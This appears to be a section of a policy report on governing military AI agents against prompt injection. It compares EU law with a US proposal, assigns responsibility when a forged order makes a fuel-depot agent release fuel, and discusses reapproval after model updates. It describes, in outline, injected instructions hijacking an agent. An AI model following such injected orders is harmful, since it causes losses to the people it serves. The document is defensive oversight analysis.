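The European Union has two laws that apply to many civilian chatbots. One of them, the AI Act, puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" uses, which include recruitment and safety functions in the supply of water, gas and electricity. A system that scores CVs would normally count as high-risk. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to change their output or behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. Prompt injection fits this description, though the article doesn't name it. Providers also have to make human oversight possible, and organisations that use the systems have to monitor them and keep logs.

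The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, such as a smart speaker or an installed app, and the remote services they need to work. Manufacturers must provide security updates and may not sell products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. It is unclear how regulators will apply this to prompt injection, a known weakness that no manufacturer can fully remove. A manufacturer would probably have to show that it had limited what an injection could do.

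| Duty | Start date |
|---|---|
| AI Act: developers of the most powerful general models must test them for serious risks, secure them and report serious incidents | 2 August 2025 |
| AI Act: duties for high-risk uses | 2 August 2026 in the original law. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
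| Cyber Resilience Act: manufacturers must report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: main security duties | 11 December 2027 |

The AI Act excludes AI that is placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes products developed or modified exclusively for defence or national security, and products specifically designed to process classified information.

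The word "exclusively" limits the exemptions in both laws. If a defence ministry buys an ordinary commercial assistant, the manufacturer keeps its duties for that product, even if the ministry's purely military use falls outside the AI Act. If the ministry also uses a military chatbot to recruit civilian staff, the AI Act can apply to it. A chatbot built for a secret military network falls outside both laws, so the ministry has to set its own rules for testing it and reporting failures.

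The laws also differ from the American proposal in what people must report and how quickly:

| | Proposed US military programme | Cyber Resilience Act | AI Act, high-risk uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Harm, near misses and exploitable weaknesses | A vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, or a severe incident | A serious incident, such as a death or a major disruption of critical infrastructure |
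| First report due | "Prompt", with no fixed time | Within 24 hours | Generally within 15 days, or two days for critical infrastructure |

The European deadlines are more precise, but the American proposal would collect more of the evidence organisations need to prevent a first attack. The American programme would count a researcher's successful demonstration as a weakness, while the Cyber Resilience Act requires a report only after someone has exploited the flaw or a severe incident has occurred.

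### Who answers for a failure

Suppose the army adopts the agent with the 10% limit, and a forged order gets it to release a tenth of one depot's fuel. The model's developer should answer for how often the model follows injected instructions and for whether the published test results were accurate. *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, says these companies have a general duty to protect their models from exploitation. But the developer didn't decide how much fuel the agent could release.

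That decision involves three other parties. The integrator, which connected the model to the depot's systems, should answer for whether the limit worked. The operator, the unit running the depot, should answer for which mailboxes it connected and how quickly it noticed the loss. The authorising official should answer for judging that the army could tolerate losing that much fuel.

If the limit held, the army suffered a loss that the official had knowingly accepted, and perhaps nobody was negligent. If the agent released half the stock because of a programming error, the integrator is mainly at fault. If the unit raised the limit to 50% for a busy week without asking, the operator is mainly at fault. An organisation that agrees on these responsibilities in advance can learn from a failure instead of arguing over whether the AI was to blame.

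An official can only accept a risk that someone has explained, so the approval should state the greatest possible loss, who can write text that the agent reads, which models may answer and how recently testers attacked them. A developer's average attack success rate isn't enough. According to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), senators from both parties proposed new reporting requirements in October for the Pentagon's large AI contractors. Such reports could give officials some of this information.

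The official who accepts the remaining risk should also be responsible for the mission it threatens. An official whose job is to expand the use of AI benefits from a quick approval, while the depot and the soldiers bear any loss. The Defense Department only partly separates these roles. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, explains that the Department's AI office, CDAO, is responsible both for deploying AI and for overseeing its responsible use. CDAO also heads the new team that will decide how to assess the models. However, DISA's authorisation process provides a separate check by the official responsible for each mission.

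The Department's responsible-AI office was also short of staff, with only three of ten posts filled by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. That month, the Department counted 378 AI use cases, or 126 for each person in the office. The three didn't have to examine every case themselves, because individual parts of the Department do most of the work of carrying out the rules. But the count doesn't reflect how many agents staff have built, and by May the Department referred to hundreds of thousands of agents.

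Congress is considering clearer lines of responsibility for network security. The House subcommittee's text would make one official accountable for the cybersecurity of the Department's networks. The Senate's version would create an Under Secretary of Defense for Cyber, Information, and Networks, according to a summary from the Senate Armed Services Committee. Either change could make it easier to determine who failed to protect a network, but someone closer to the depots would still have to decide how much fuel the army can risk.

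### Approval after a model update

Tests of the data agent DB-GPT suggest that a new model may resist most attacks better than the old one but still be worse at some. An official who approved an agent based on one model's results therefore can't assume that those results apply to the next model.

ChatGPT Mil took about six months from the start of work to its launch, and developers now release improved models more often than that. If the military repeated the entire approval for every update and each one took as long, it would always be using old models, which are usually easier to hijack.

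The House subcommittee's text aims to make new AI systems available on the Department's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. It would require security testing, including simulated attacks, but let officials reuse earlier approval documents. It would also create a register of model versions and their security status. Section 1521 of the 2026 act separately introduced mandatory timelines for authorising officials' work on cloud services, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

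The 30-day goal is reasonable if officials treat the model separately from what it is allowed to do. At the fuel depots, a new model changes the chance that the agent follows a forged order, but the 10% limit still caps how much it can release in a day. Testers can attack the new model for a few days and restore the old one if the new one does worse. The Five Eyes guidance also recommends keeping a way to return to a version known to work.

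Quick approval is much riskier when the model is the main safeguard. If the agent could release any amount of fuel, and the official had accepted this because the old model resisted nearly every attack, a new model would remove the basis for that decision, so the official would need to reassess the use from the beginning.

The AI Act makes a similar distinction for high-risk uses. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment, but a provider can include certain planned changes in the original assessment. A supplier could cover routine model updates this way by stating which tests a new version must pass, but couldn't reasonably cover adding a payment system to a chatbot that had only answered questions.

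The approval should also cover models that users don't know they are using. For example, when a filter flags a request, Anthropic's products sometimes pass it to an older model. If testers examined only the newer model, the official has approved a different system from the one people use.

Finally, an agent can become more dangerous without any model update. If the depot connects the agent to a mailbox that suppliers can write to, or raises its limit from 10% to 20%, the old test results may still be correct, but the official approved a smaller risk. The depot needs a new decision before it makes either change.
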